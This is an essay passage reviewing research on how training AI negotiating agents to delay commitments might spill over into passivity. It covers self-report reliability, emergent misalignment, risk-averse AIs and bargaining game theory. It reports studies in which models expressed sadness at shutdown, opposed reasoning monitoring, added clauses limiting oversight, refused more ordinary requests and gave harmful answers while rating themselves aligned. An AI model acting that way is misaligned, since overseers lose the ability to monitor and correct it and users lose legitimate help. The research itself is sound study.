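Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They used the lottery and insecure-code settings, and a game in which the model tries to make its partner say a particular word without using it. They then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answers matched the trained disposition every time for risk, 85% of the time for code, and 66% and 56% of the time for two target words in the word game.

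Training a very small addition to one layer of the network, which could push that layer's output along a single direction, was enough to produce these results. Steering the original model with one fixed vector, without the addition, produced the same self-descriptions at about the same rates.

This makes the lottery result look less like introspection. A constant push towards risk might make "risk" a more likely answer whenever risk is an option, whether the model is choosing between two lotteries or describing its preferences. The model could then describe itself correctly without using any information about itself. A study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes, is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without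 seeing any of their own choices, and a general leaning towards one kind of word would not produce a set of numbers.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the self-descriptions were specific to each domain. They trained one copy of a model on risky choices and another on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The values were between −0.27 and 0.19. When they applied the risk vectors to questions about code, the model described its code as insecure only about a fifth of the time.

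This is mildly reassuring about training for restraint, because a self-description learned in bargaining might not spread to other tasks. But lotteries and memory leaks have very little in common, whereas putting off a binding demand and putting off a refund are both delays. A model might well represent the two delays in similar ways, so the self-description could still carry over.

### How well self-reports match conduct

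If self-reports were reliable, a developer could check for side effects by asking an agent trained not to commit early whether it had become indecisive. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, report encouraging results. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then realigned them with correct versions of the same data. At each stage, they scored the models' answers for harm and had the models rate themselves. Some ratings were indirect. For instance, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

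On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating for misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after training on the bad data and fell to 0.19 after the repair. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rating and harmful output was 0.79. However, the 15 included original, misaligned and repaired models, so much of the correlation may come from large differences between the three groups. The correlation doesn't show that self-ratings can detect a subtle change.

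The repaired models are more worrying. Among those trained on trivia, the average self-rating had fallen by more than three quarters, to 0.14, but the harmfulness score had fallen by less than half, to 0.43. The two scores are not directly comparable because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers. The gap came from the smaller models, while the full-size model had largely recovered on both measures. A developer who retrained a passive agent and then asked it whether the problem was gone could be told too early that it was.

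In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of flawed data. They then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The copies trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when the researchers counted the worst of ten attempts at each test question, the security and legal models gave harmful answers to 97% and 92% of the questions, as often as the models that chose the misaligned system.

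The researchers also showed each model a harmful and a harmless answer, one of which it had written, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial-advice model chose 99% of its most harmful answers, while the insecure-code model chose 14% of its most harmful answers and 97% of its harmless ones. A Llama model showed the same split, though less clearly.

Even the accurate reports may not come from self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious assistant would call itself malicious because that character would say so. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. The three models that always identified with the aligned system still rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment on other questions, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Asking a restrained agent a single question about its character would therefore be a poor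 test.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models know their ordinary behaviour, using nine evaluations and 12 model set-ups, including recent frontier models. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, in each subject of a general-knowledge test, and asked the model to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give way in any subject.

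Across the evaluations, models' predictions about themselves barely correlated with their measured behaviour (0.04). Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking it about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. So the predictions mostly reflected a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking models about themselves mainly made the predictions more flattering. When a high rate of some behaviour was harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent.

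These findings are compatible with those of *Tell me about yourself*, which asked models about one strong disposition they had recently acquired. Blandfort and Pawar asked how existing tendencies vary from one situation to the next. They suggest that the rate at which a model shows a tendency exists only in its responses across many contexts, so no single run of the network contains it. This may also explain why an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, which dealt with properties of single responses, found that models predicted their own responses better than other models could.

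An agent trained not to commit early might correctly answer "Do you put off binding commitments?", which resembles the questions in *Tell me about yourself*. The question that matters for spillover is more like "How often do you stall over refunds?", which is closer to what Blandfort and Pawar asked. A developer who asks it should also put it to the model from before this training, and ask both models the same question about AI agents in general. If the trained model's answer has changed only for itself, that is at least a reason to measure its behavior.

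Teaching the agent to predict its own behaviour better is not a simple remedy. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly learned to describe how they had behaved before it.

### Training models to make claims about themselves

In the experiments above, researchers changed a model's conduct and then asked it to describe itself. To find out whether self-descriptions matter, researchers can instead train a model to describe itself differently and observe what else changes. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consciousness Cluster* with GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious. They fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be a conscious AI with feelings, then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

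The model now sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed opposition to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration. The shift was broad compared with controls in which the model was trained to claim that it was not conscious or that it was running on a toaster. Two open-weight models shifted in the same directions, but less.

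The change also affected some of the model's actions. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. But it did so openly and only when invited, and it stayed helpful on tasks that it said went against its preferences. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests measure what the model says about its preferences. They also found that instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than the fine-tuning, so the trained model may have learned to play a role.

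Training a model to describe itself in a certain way can therefore change its other opinions too. A model trained for restraint that learns to call itself unfit to decide could also pick up what usually accompanies that admission in human writing, such as apology, deference and a wish for somebody else to take responsibility. The training may also change how the model sees others. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety training which made models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves also made them less inclined to attribute minds to animals. Similarly, an agent that has learned to treat its own word as provisional might expect everyone else's word to be provisional too, though this is a guess that would be easy to test.

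*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) examines traits closer to those that matter in negotiation. It describes fine-tuning models on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation, then separately measuring how firmly they commit to an answer, how accurate they remain when a user voices an opinion, how sycophantic they are, and how readily they change their answers under pressure. The four measures did not change together, and the pattern depended on the base model. A single "assertiveness" score would have hidden these differences, and a result from one base model may not hold for another.

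In the work on flawed advice, changing what a model said about itself had little effect on how it behaved. Weckauff and colleagues trained models on Chua's consciousness examples before the harmful data. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful data, but gave harmful answers about as often. When the consciousness examples came after the harmful data, both self-rated misalignment and harm fell, but examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced the harm by a similar amount. In both datasets, an AI calmly discusses its own nature, which may have strengthened the ordinary Assistant character regardless of what it claimed about consciousness.

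Training an AI on text about what AIs are like can affect its autonomous behaviour. Anthropic reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs worked surprisingly well at reducing misconduct in autonomous tasks. These texts also teach values and ways of reasoning, so the improvement may not have come from a change in how Claude sees itself.

### Testing whether the self-description is a cause

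An agent trained not to commit early might say "I'm not really in a position to decide" when asked about itself, and also stall over refunds. The self-description may just be a phrase the agent learned from its training data, it may result from passivity that has another cause, or it may be causing the passivity. The agent's answer and the stalled refunds fit all three explanations, but each calls for a different remedy. Rewriting such phrases in the training data would change how the agent describes itself, but it wouldn't fix passivity that has another cause.

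An experiment could separate these explanations by training five copies of a model on the same examples of restraint, which would contain only actions and no first-person remarks. Three copies would also learn to describe themselves, one as careful, one as out of its depth and one as not bound by what it says. These descriptions would have to be general, because a model trained on "I pass refunds to a manager" could learn it as an instruction, and the test would then show only that the model follows instructions. A fourth copy would train on the same descriptions in the third person, as facts about some other AI system, to check whether the vocabulary alone has an effect. A fifth would train on the same amount of unrelated text, as a baseline.

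All five copies would then handle refunds and loading slots in sessions where nobody asks them about themselves. If the self-descriptions are only wording, the copies will answer differently in interviews but behave alike at work. If the descriptions influence conduct, the copy that calls itself out of its depth should avoid deciding refunds that the others approve, and the copy that calls itself unbound should approve the refunds but sell the haulier's slot. General damage from extra training would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because it would tend to make all the copies worse in similar ways.

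This would show that a self-description can change conduct, but not that restraint training works through one. To test that, researchers would need a copy of the model that was trained only on the restraint examples and became passive. Using the methods of Bozoukov and colleagues, they could look for the internal direction that represents the model's description of itself as unfit to decide, and remove it while the agent handles refunds. If the agent then stalls much less, and removing random directions of the same size has no such effect, the self-description probably helped cause the stalling. If the agent also still avoids committing too early in bargaining, the developer could remove this direction to reduce the passivity while keeping the restraint.

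Such a removal may be feasible. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles within each model, so researchers could remove one without directly removing the other. The two could still be causally linked, because a later layer of the network can read one direction and write to another, and only carrying out the removal can show whether they are.

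Truth classifiers, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, could help identify when a model's self-description is only wording. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) used several of them to check whether open-weight models were lying when they denied being sentient, and the models appeared not to be. If a restrained agent calls itself incompetent but the classifiers indicate that it represents this as false, it has probably just learned a phrase. Even if they indicate that it represents the statement as true, this may not affect what the agent does.

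The refund tests should run both in fresh sessions and at the end of long negotiation logs. An agent that can read forty of its own deferrals in a log has evidence about what sort of agent it is, even if training left no lasting self-image in its weights. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* lists whether models form self-concepts by observing their own output among its open projects. If the agent stalls only after long logs, clearing or summarising its history between tasks might be enough to prevent the stalling.

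## Passivity and indecision

An agent that delays a refund decision is making a mistake only if deciding at once would serve its principal better. Some delays are worthwhile, so the number of times a restrained agent answers "not yet" is not enough to show whether it has become passive. Evaluators also need to know how much harm the delay did and how hard a wrong decision would have been to reverse.

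### When waiting is a mistake

Suppose an agent can close a deal that has a 0.55 probability of gaining its principal 100 and otherwise loses 100. If the agent waits, it learns which will happen and can turn down a bad deal, but the principal loses something from the delay itself.

If the loss is permanent, closing the deal now is worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10 on average. An agent that waits closes the deal only when it is good, which is worth 0.55 × 100 = 55 on average, minus the value lost to the delay. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay reduces the value by less than 45.

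If the principal can get out of a bad deal for 10, a wrong decision costs 10 instead of 100, so closing now is worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 10 = 50.5. Waiting is still worth 55 minus its cost, so it is better only if it costs less than 4.5.

In general, let p be the probability of success, G the gain from success, L the loss from failure that remains after any repair, and D the loss from delay. Acting now is worth pG − (1 − p)L and waiting is worth pG − D, so waiting is better when D is less than (1 − p)L, the expected loss that waiting prevents. The size of the possible gain doesn't affect this comparison, provided that acting now is better than not acting at all.

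Real inquiries often fail to settle the question. If the agent has only an even chance of learning the answer, and otherwise faces the same choice as before, the two limits halve to 22.5 and 2.25. The offer may also lapse while the agent is making up its mind. If that is the only cost of waiting, the agent should accept up to an 82% chance of losing the deal when the loss is permanent, but only an 8% chance when the principal can undo it. (In a negotiation, a counterpart may also use the time to commit first.)

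| | The loss is permanent | The principal can undo the loss for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting now | 10 | 50.5 |
| Value of waiting, before its cost | 55 | 55 |
| Highest cost at which waiting pays | 45 | 4.5 |
| Highest acceptable chance of losing the deal | 82% | 8% |

An agent that has over-generalised its restraint waits in both columns. If every delay reduces the payoff by 20, waiting is always worth 35. That is 25 more than acting now when the loss is permanent, but 15.5 less when the principal can undo it. An agent that never waits would therefore do better on average than one that always waits if fewer than about 38% of its decisions were permanent. The share is probably far lower for an agent that mostly handles refunds, meeting rooms and draft emails.

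Waiting can also be irreversible. If a supplier's offer expires at midnight, an agent that postpones its answer until morning has declined the offer for good. An agent that had learned to avoid irreversible steps when it lacks information would notice this, but one that had only learned to postpone would not.

### OpenAI's training in beneficial traits

The closest measured case is *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. The researchers rewarded a model for showing fifteen "beneficial traits", two of which resemble commitment restraint. "Downside-aware planning" means spotting hazards early, matching caution to the stakes and proceeding in reversible steps. One example in the paper is avoiding irreversible commitments in a business decision. "Option-preserving patience" means resisting short-term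 gains and giving weight to keeping future options open.

A language model wrote the training conversations, each combining one trait with one of twelve fields, such as health, law, business or games between several agents. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. In one, a director wants the status lights on a fleet of 620 warehouse robots brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, but the brightness is built into the robots' firmware. In the model answer, the assistant advises against updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and suggests trying a visual workaround first. If that fails, it suggests updating a few robots while they are on their chargers, with a way to roll the change back.

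This answer is cautious, but it still gives the director a plan that fits into 50 minutes. A restraint dataset full of answers like this would probably teach an agent something quite different from a dataset full of "not yet" replies.

The beneficial conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. The baseline model was trained with the same amount of compute on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the model trained with the beneficial conversations scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. For downside-aware planning, the scores were 0.576 and 0.372.

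Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 evaluations from outside the trait dataset, some public and some internal to OpenAI. These covered subjects such as deception, health advice and reward hacking (gaming how a task is scored). The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real users, which makes it harder for a model to do well just by recognising a test. The trained model beat the baseline on 14 of those, though by a smaller average margin of 3.6 points.

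They also tested whether the effect generalizes to other domains. For another model, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and it still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Conversely, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

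This is good evidence that training on sensible answers in one field can change behaviour in unrelated fields, so broad spillover does not require harmful data. The spillover was welcome here because the reward favoured broadly good conduct. If a developer rewarded delay in bargaining, delay might spread to other fields just as easily, although nobody has tested this.

The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations with the original reward, but on none when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. This makes it somewhat less likely that scenarios about greedy counterparts would change a restrained agent's outlook regardless of how it answered. But Kumar and colleagues did find such an effect in models that learned from documents instead of rewards,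 and the ten evaluations did not measure trust.

### Refusals and needless questions

Refusals are the easiest sign of passivity to count, and the trained model refused more often than the baseline. On the alignment evaluations, a classifier judged that the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. In everyday chat, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, or about one more refusal in every 80 conversations.

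Many alignment evaluations prompt the model to misbehave, so some of the extra refusals are probably right. Refusals rose most, from 7% to 40%, on an evaluation of users' emotional reliance on the model. But they also rose from 0.7% to 8.5% on a set of medical questions, where refusing is less clearly appropriate. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the increase in refusals in everyday chat is meaningful in relative terms and that the training can make a model somewhat more conservative in ordinary use.

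Counting refusals also misses hedging. One user whose eyes itched every spring asked for a definite diagnosis. The baseline model answered that it was classic hay fever. The trained model said that seasonal allergies were the best fit but that it couldn't diagnose the user for certain online. The trained model's answer is more accurate and still useful, but a model that hedged every answer like this would soon seem indecisive.

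To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 of the differences were individually significant, so its answers were better overall. On a few evaluations, however, refusals may account for much of the improvement. In a test for scheming, refusals rose from 27.3% to 37.4%, while the score on questions that both models answered rose only from 0.549 to 0.551.

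This check also leaves out every question that the trained model refused and the baseline answered, which is where passivity would show. To find out whether users were wrongly refused, someone would have to read the extra refusals from everyday chat and judge how many should have been answers.

Two other results count against general passivity. One evaluation measured how well a model avoids asking for clarification it doesn't need. On questions that both models answered, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.352 (higher is better). Both scores are low, and the classifier counted over a third of each model's responses on this evaluation as refusals, but the training did not make needless questions more common.

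The trained model also lost no measured capability. Its score rose from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks, and from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions. It also did slightly better in competition mathematics and in following instructions, though these gains could be chance. An agent that kept stopping halfway through coding tasks would be unlikely to gain seven points on SWE-Bench Pro. However, these tests set a definite task and don't measure whether the model can decide when to act, so an agent could do well on them and still hesitate over whether to issue a refund.

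Three of the 53 evaluations got significantly worse, as did one evaluation of the health-only model. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name these evaluations in the main text or the appendix, so any of them could concern indecision.

Another set of tests bears on whether a principal's instructions could make an over-cautious agent less cautious. Jagadeesh and colleagues added prompts that told the models to play a bad medical adviser. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. A prompt asking for careful medical guidance helped both models about equally. If trained restraint behaves similarly, an agent should still respond to a reasonable instruction such as "decide refunds under $100 yourself".

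The trained model also held up better than a comparison model when both were fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Its score on a set of general alignment questions fell by 0.07, while the comparison model's fell by 0.46. But the comparison model had not gone through any of the reinforcement learning, so the beneficial traits may not explain the difference.

### Why the OpenAI study cannot isolate restraint

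Jagadeesh and colleagues trained all fifteen traits together and did not train versions with only one trait or with one left out. So the extra refusals could come from downside-aware planning, from patience, or from a trait that has little to do with either, such as protecting human safety and dignity.

Several of the other traits also work against passivity. "Bounded initiative" means taking ownership of an ambiguous task and moving it forward through reversible steps. "Controlled exploration" includes settling on one path once there is good reason to, and "de-escalatory firmness" means handling conflict without giving in or escalating. The dataset therefore included what were in effect contrast examples, which may be why the model became only slightly more conservative in everyday chat, though the caution might have stayed limited even without them.

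Jagadeesh and colleagues directly scored seven traits, but these did not include patience or initiative, so they did not directly measure the balance between the two. Training one model with the traits that favour action and another without them, then comparing how often each asks needless questions, would show how much those traits affect this behaviour. This would still not fully test commitment restraint, because avoiding an irreversible business decision is different from putting off a binding demand against a rival.

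### The lean towards inaction in chat models

A developer would normally apply restraint training to a model already trained as a chat assistant, and such models may already favour inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing, and so to prefer doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models have a stronger omission bias than people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that study's result as a bias of 45 percentage points in models and 5 in people.

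Cheung and colleagues replicated the bias in a preregistered study with 474 human participants, and again with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could flip their advice. Cheung told 404 Media that this second bias was surprising because people don't show it.

To find the source of the biases, they compared three versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only pre-training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, this suggests that the biases come from chat training rather than from fine-tuning in general. Maier told PsyPost that efforts to match the company's and users' idea of good chatbot behaviour had,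 paradoxically, "induced the biases documented in our paper". The comparison covers only one family of models, and newer chat training may have different effects.

If the result holds more widely, restraint training would reinforce a tendency the model already has. The bias towards "no" also complicates any test of restraint. An agent that answers "no" to "Should I sign now?" looks restrained, but if it also answers "no" to "Should I wait?", both answers may reflect only that bias. A test should therefore include both questions.

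Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *OMIT the Action* to separate a preference for inaction from a view about the outcome. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in pain on the road, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver asks, and in the second, unless the driver objects. If a model advises the driver to do nothing in both versions, the deer is left to suffer in the first and put down in the second, so the advice can't be based on a view of what is best for the deer.

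Across 218 such pairs, the eight models tested chose inaction in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time. In each of three model families, the larger model did so less often than the smaller one, with the biggest drop in Llama 3.1, from 49% to 11%. These rates are higher than one should expect in ordinary work, because Lee and colleagues picked scenarios on which moral theories disagree. In a random sample from their full pool of scenarios, the average rate was about 17%, compared with 30% in the selected set.

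Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but was the most prone to the opposite problem, choosing to act in both versions 23% of the time. A developer who trains an agent to be less passive should therefore check that it hasn't become reckless.

More deliberation did not always help. Omission bias fell on average when a prompt asked the model to state a moral principle first and then apply it. It rose when the prompt asked for a tentative answer, then an argument against that answer, then a final decision. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with inaction may then rationalise it. The favoured answer in the shipping example opens with "I haven't done this yet" and gives its reasons afterwards. By analogy, training examples of restraint might be safer if the reasons came first, though Lee and colleagues tested only prompts, not training.

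The same reversal of defaults would help distinguish a careful business agent from a passive one. A contract for port berths might renew tonight unless the agent cancels it, or lapse unless the agent renews it. If the terms and facts were the same, a careful agent would make the same choice in both cases, whether to keep the contract or give it up. A passive agent, by doing nothing, would keep it in the first case and lose it in the second.

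### Risk-averse AIs

Researchers who want to train AIs to be cautious in a different way have had to consider the same side effect. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill argue that companies should train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it had goals its developers never intended, it should prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on seizing power.

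Thornley and MacAskill's target is the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α, set at 0.01 in their main example, controls how strongly it dislikes risk. Excessive caution can lead to misconduct as well as inaction, as they show with an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI cooperates when α is 0.01, but if α is much higher it tries to steal the $10 because that is the surer gain.

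They also expect that risk aversion could bring other traits with it. They suggest that risk-averse characters in a model's pre-training data may be unambitious, timid, easily satisfied, or regretful when bets don't pay off. They consider some of these traits good and others bad, and call for experiments to find out which a developer is likely to get.

A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might also disobey an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because following it would add a tiny chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill argue that paying the AI would reduce this problem, since it could use the money to soften a catastrophe, but they accept that payment would not eliminate it. They recommend giving such AIs goals closer to following instructions within limits. A restrained agent could similarly fail if it treated every remote chance of lock-in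 as a reason to hold off.

Proponents of risk-averse AIs answer the charge that these AIs would be less useful mainly by arguing that the AI is cautious only about its own resources. An investment fund pays its traders in a way that encourages them to take more risk with the fund's money than they would with their own, and a developer could do the same with an AI. This defence does not apply to commitment restraint, which directly affects decisions the agent makes on its principal's behalf, so excessive restraint harms the principal.

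Critics of the proposal object that payment can only draw out work as good as the payer can measure, so risk-averse AIs may be least useful for tasks such as safety research, where quality is hard to judge. A reader of Forethought's newsletter supported the proposal by arguing that, without diminishing returns, an AI might finish its task and then use up the world's resources making ever more certain that it had succeeded. A restrained agent needs a similar limit on checking. In the example of the deal, an agent that kept investigating after the delay had cost more than the expected loss would be wasting its principal's money, however useful the next fact might seem.

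In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. They then trained each of four open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families to answer as a copy of itself would with the description in its prompt. They tried to word the descriptions so that the character would not be timid. One description includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid" and says that the character never gives up a plainly good bet just to remove a tiny chance of loss. When a description included worked examples, half of them favoured the gamble.

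Most of the models' other abilities and attitudes changed little. Every model's average score on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. But after training, one of the four models, the larger Gemma, answered without calculating on gambles where the intended character would be nearly indifferent, and it was too cautious every time. These mistakes were minor by the character's own standards, since the two options were almost equally good, but their consistency suggests that the model had learned a general preference for safety without learning how much safety was worth.

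All four models also became more likely to choose a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. Few people would expect this from a character described as careful and risk-averse. It is also the opposite of the patience that restraint is meant to teach, so a developer shouldn't assume that a more cautious model will also be more patient.

Models trained directly on examples of risk-averse choices sometimes took too much risk rather than too little. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu of options and let these models divide a budget freely, the models often answered in the format of their training data and put the whole budget on the gamble. An agent trained on examples of restraint in a single format could also be too timid in some settings and too bold in others, and an average across settings might hide both errors.

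Current frontier models already become more cautious as the stakes grow. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. The cause is unclear. The frontier models may be copying human attitudes from their training data, or extensive safety training may have taught them to be more cautious when the consequences are larger.

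Decisions involving large sums are often irreversible, so a restrained agent could learn to treat a large sum as a reason to wait. It would then delay a $10 million order that the principal could cancel for free, but rush to accept a $500 contract that the principal could not cancel. A developer who tested the agent only on small refunds would not notice the problem.

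## How waiting to commit can be exploited

Better training could stop an agent from stalling over an order it could cancel for free, but even an agent that judges every delay correctly can still lose to a rival that commits first. Suppose the shipping company's rival publishes an irrevocable demand for 80% of the berths while the agent is still asking the port what each side has filed. If a deadlock would leave both companies with nothing, the agent's best remaining option is to take the other 20%.

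### What waiting costs in a simple game

An agent and its rival divide a pie worth 100. Each either demands 80 and stands firm, or yields. The table lists the agent's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Agent stands firm | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither side can see the other's choice before making its own. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. This game has one equilibrium in which both sides use the same strategy, standing firm with some probability q. Standing firm earns 80(1 − q) on average and yielding earns 20q + 50(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.6, which gives each side 32 on average. Both stand firm 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so conflict destroys 36 of the 100 on average.

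Now suppose everyone knows that the agent waits. The agent gets 20 if its rival commits first and 50 if the rival also waits. If a share x of rivals commit first, the agent's expected payoff is 50 − 30x, which is more than 32 only if x is below 60%.

In the equilibrium, rivals stand firm 60% of the time, and yielding to them is worth 32 to the agent, the same as its equilibrium payoff. Waiting therefore doesn't lower the agent's payoff unless rivals adapt to it. If they all adapt, the agent's payoff falls from 32 to 20 and the rival's rises from 32 to 80. Ending the conflict saves 36, but the rival gains all of that plus another 12 from the agent.

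If every agent waited, each would earn 50 instead of 32. But an agent that commits early while all the others wait earns 80. If developers copied whichever policy earned more, early commitment would spread until 60% of agents committed early and both policies earned 32 again. A developer therefore gains if other developers train their agents to wait, whether or not its own agents do.

These payoffs are invented, and the result depends on how one-sided a deal the rival can impose. If an agent that yields gets s, the equilibrium probability of standing firm is 1 − s/50.

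| Left for an agent that yields | Chance that each stands firm | Chance of conflict | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 36% | 32 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |

An agent that every rival exploits gets the amount in the first column, which is never more than 12.5 below the amount in the last column. When the rival can demand nearly everything, waiting and racing both earn almost nothing. The loss can be much larger when compared with an even split.

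The rival must also make a commitment that it can't withdraw and the agent can verify, because an agent that has waited can refuse a bluff.

### What repetition and reputation change

In *Lecture 12* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's description of bargaining as a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions". An agent can establish such a commitment through a contract, a change to its code or a record of past behaviour. If it has turned down every lopsided deal so far, its next refusal may be believable without a contract.

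One argument, though, suggests that a record of refusals should not help the agent. Suppose the agent will meet 100 rivals in turn, and each can see how the earlier meetings went. In the last meeting, refusing a rival that has committed to 80 gets the agent nothing instead of 20, and it has no later rival to impress, so it yields. The 99th rival can work this out and knows that a refusal won't influence the 100th, so the agent has no reason to refuse the 99th either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first. Economists call this the chain store paradox, after a story about a chain that fights off local competitors. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, explains why the conclusion seems unreasonable. If the chain has fought the first 100 competitors, the next one would be rash to expect it not to fight.

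In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all previous play. If the opponents think there is any chance, however small, that the player always follows the fixed strategy it would most like to commit to, a sufficiently patient player gets at least close to the payoff it would get by actually committing to it. This holds in every Nash equilibrium.

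Manea (2016) sets out the proof in a few lines in *Reputation*, and it also limits how many times the agent must refuse to build the reputation. Suppose rivals start with a 1% suspicion that the agent always refuses lopsided deals. A rival that commits to 80 gets nothing if the agent refuses, and it could have had 50 by waiting, so committing is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the chance of refusal is below 37.5%. Each time a rival commits on that expectation and the agent refuses anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that the agent always refuses by at least 1/0.375, or about 2.7. Starting from 1%, this can happen at most four times, because a fifth would take the probability above 100%.

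So the agent loses at most four deals and gets 50 from each of the other rivals. Over 100 meetings it averages at least 48, compared with 20 if it always yields. Even if the initial suspicion is one in a million, it loses at most 14 deals and averages at least 43. An agent can therefore delay committing and still be fairly safe, as long as rivals think it might refuse.

That condition could easily fail for a trained model. If rivals learn from the developer's documentation, or from inspecting the model, that it always takes the best offer still available, the suspicion starts at zero and stays there however much it is multiplied. Rivals also need to see the record, and most commercial negotiations are private. Copies of one model also act for many principals, so a refusal today loses one company its deal and mostly benefits other companies whose agents share the model's reputation. The company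 losing the deal would prefer its copy to take the 20.

The same theorem implies that a long-lived rival can exploit agents that wait, even if it cannot bind itself, by insisting on 80 with everyone it meets. Newcomers should yield once they think the rival is more than 60% likely to insist. If their initial suspicion is 1%, the rival faces resistance at most nine times.

Reputation protects a player less when both sides are long-lived and equally patient. Wolitzky explains that greater patience makes a player willing to hold out more often, but the opponent then needs proportionally more convincing. He describes a result by Cripps and Thomas in which two patient players who want exactly the same outcome can still both end up with almost nothing.

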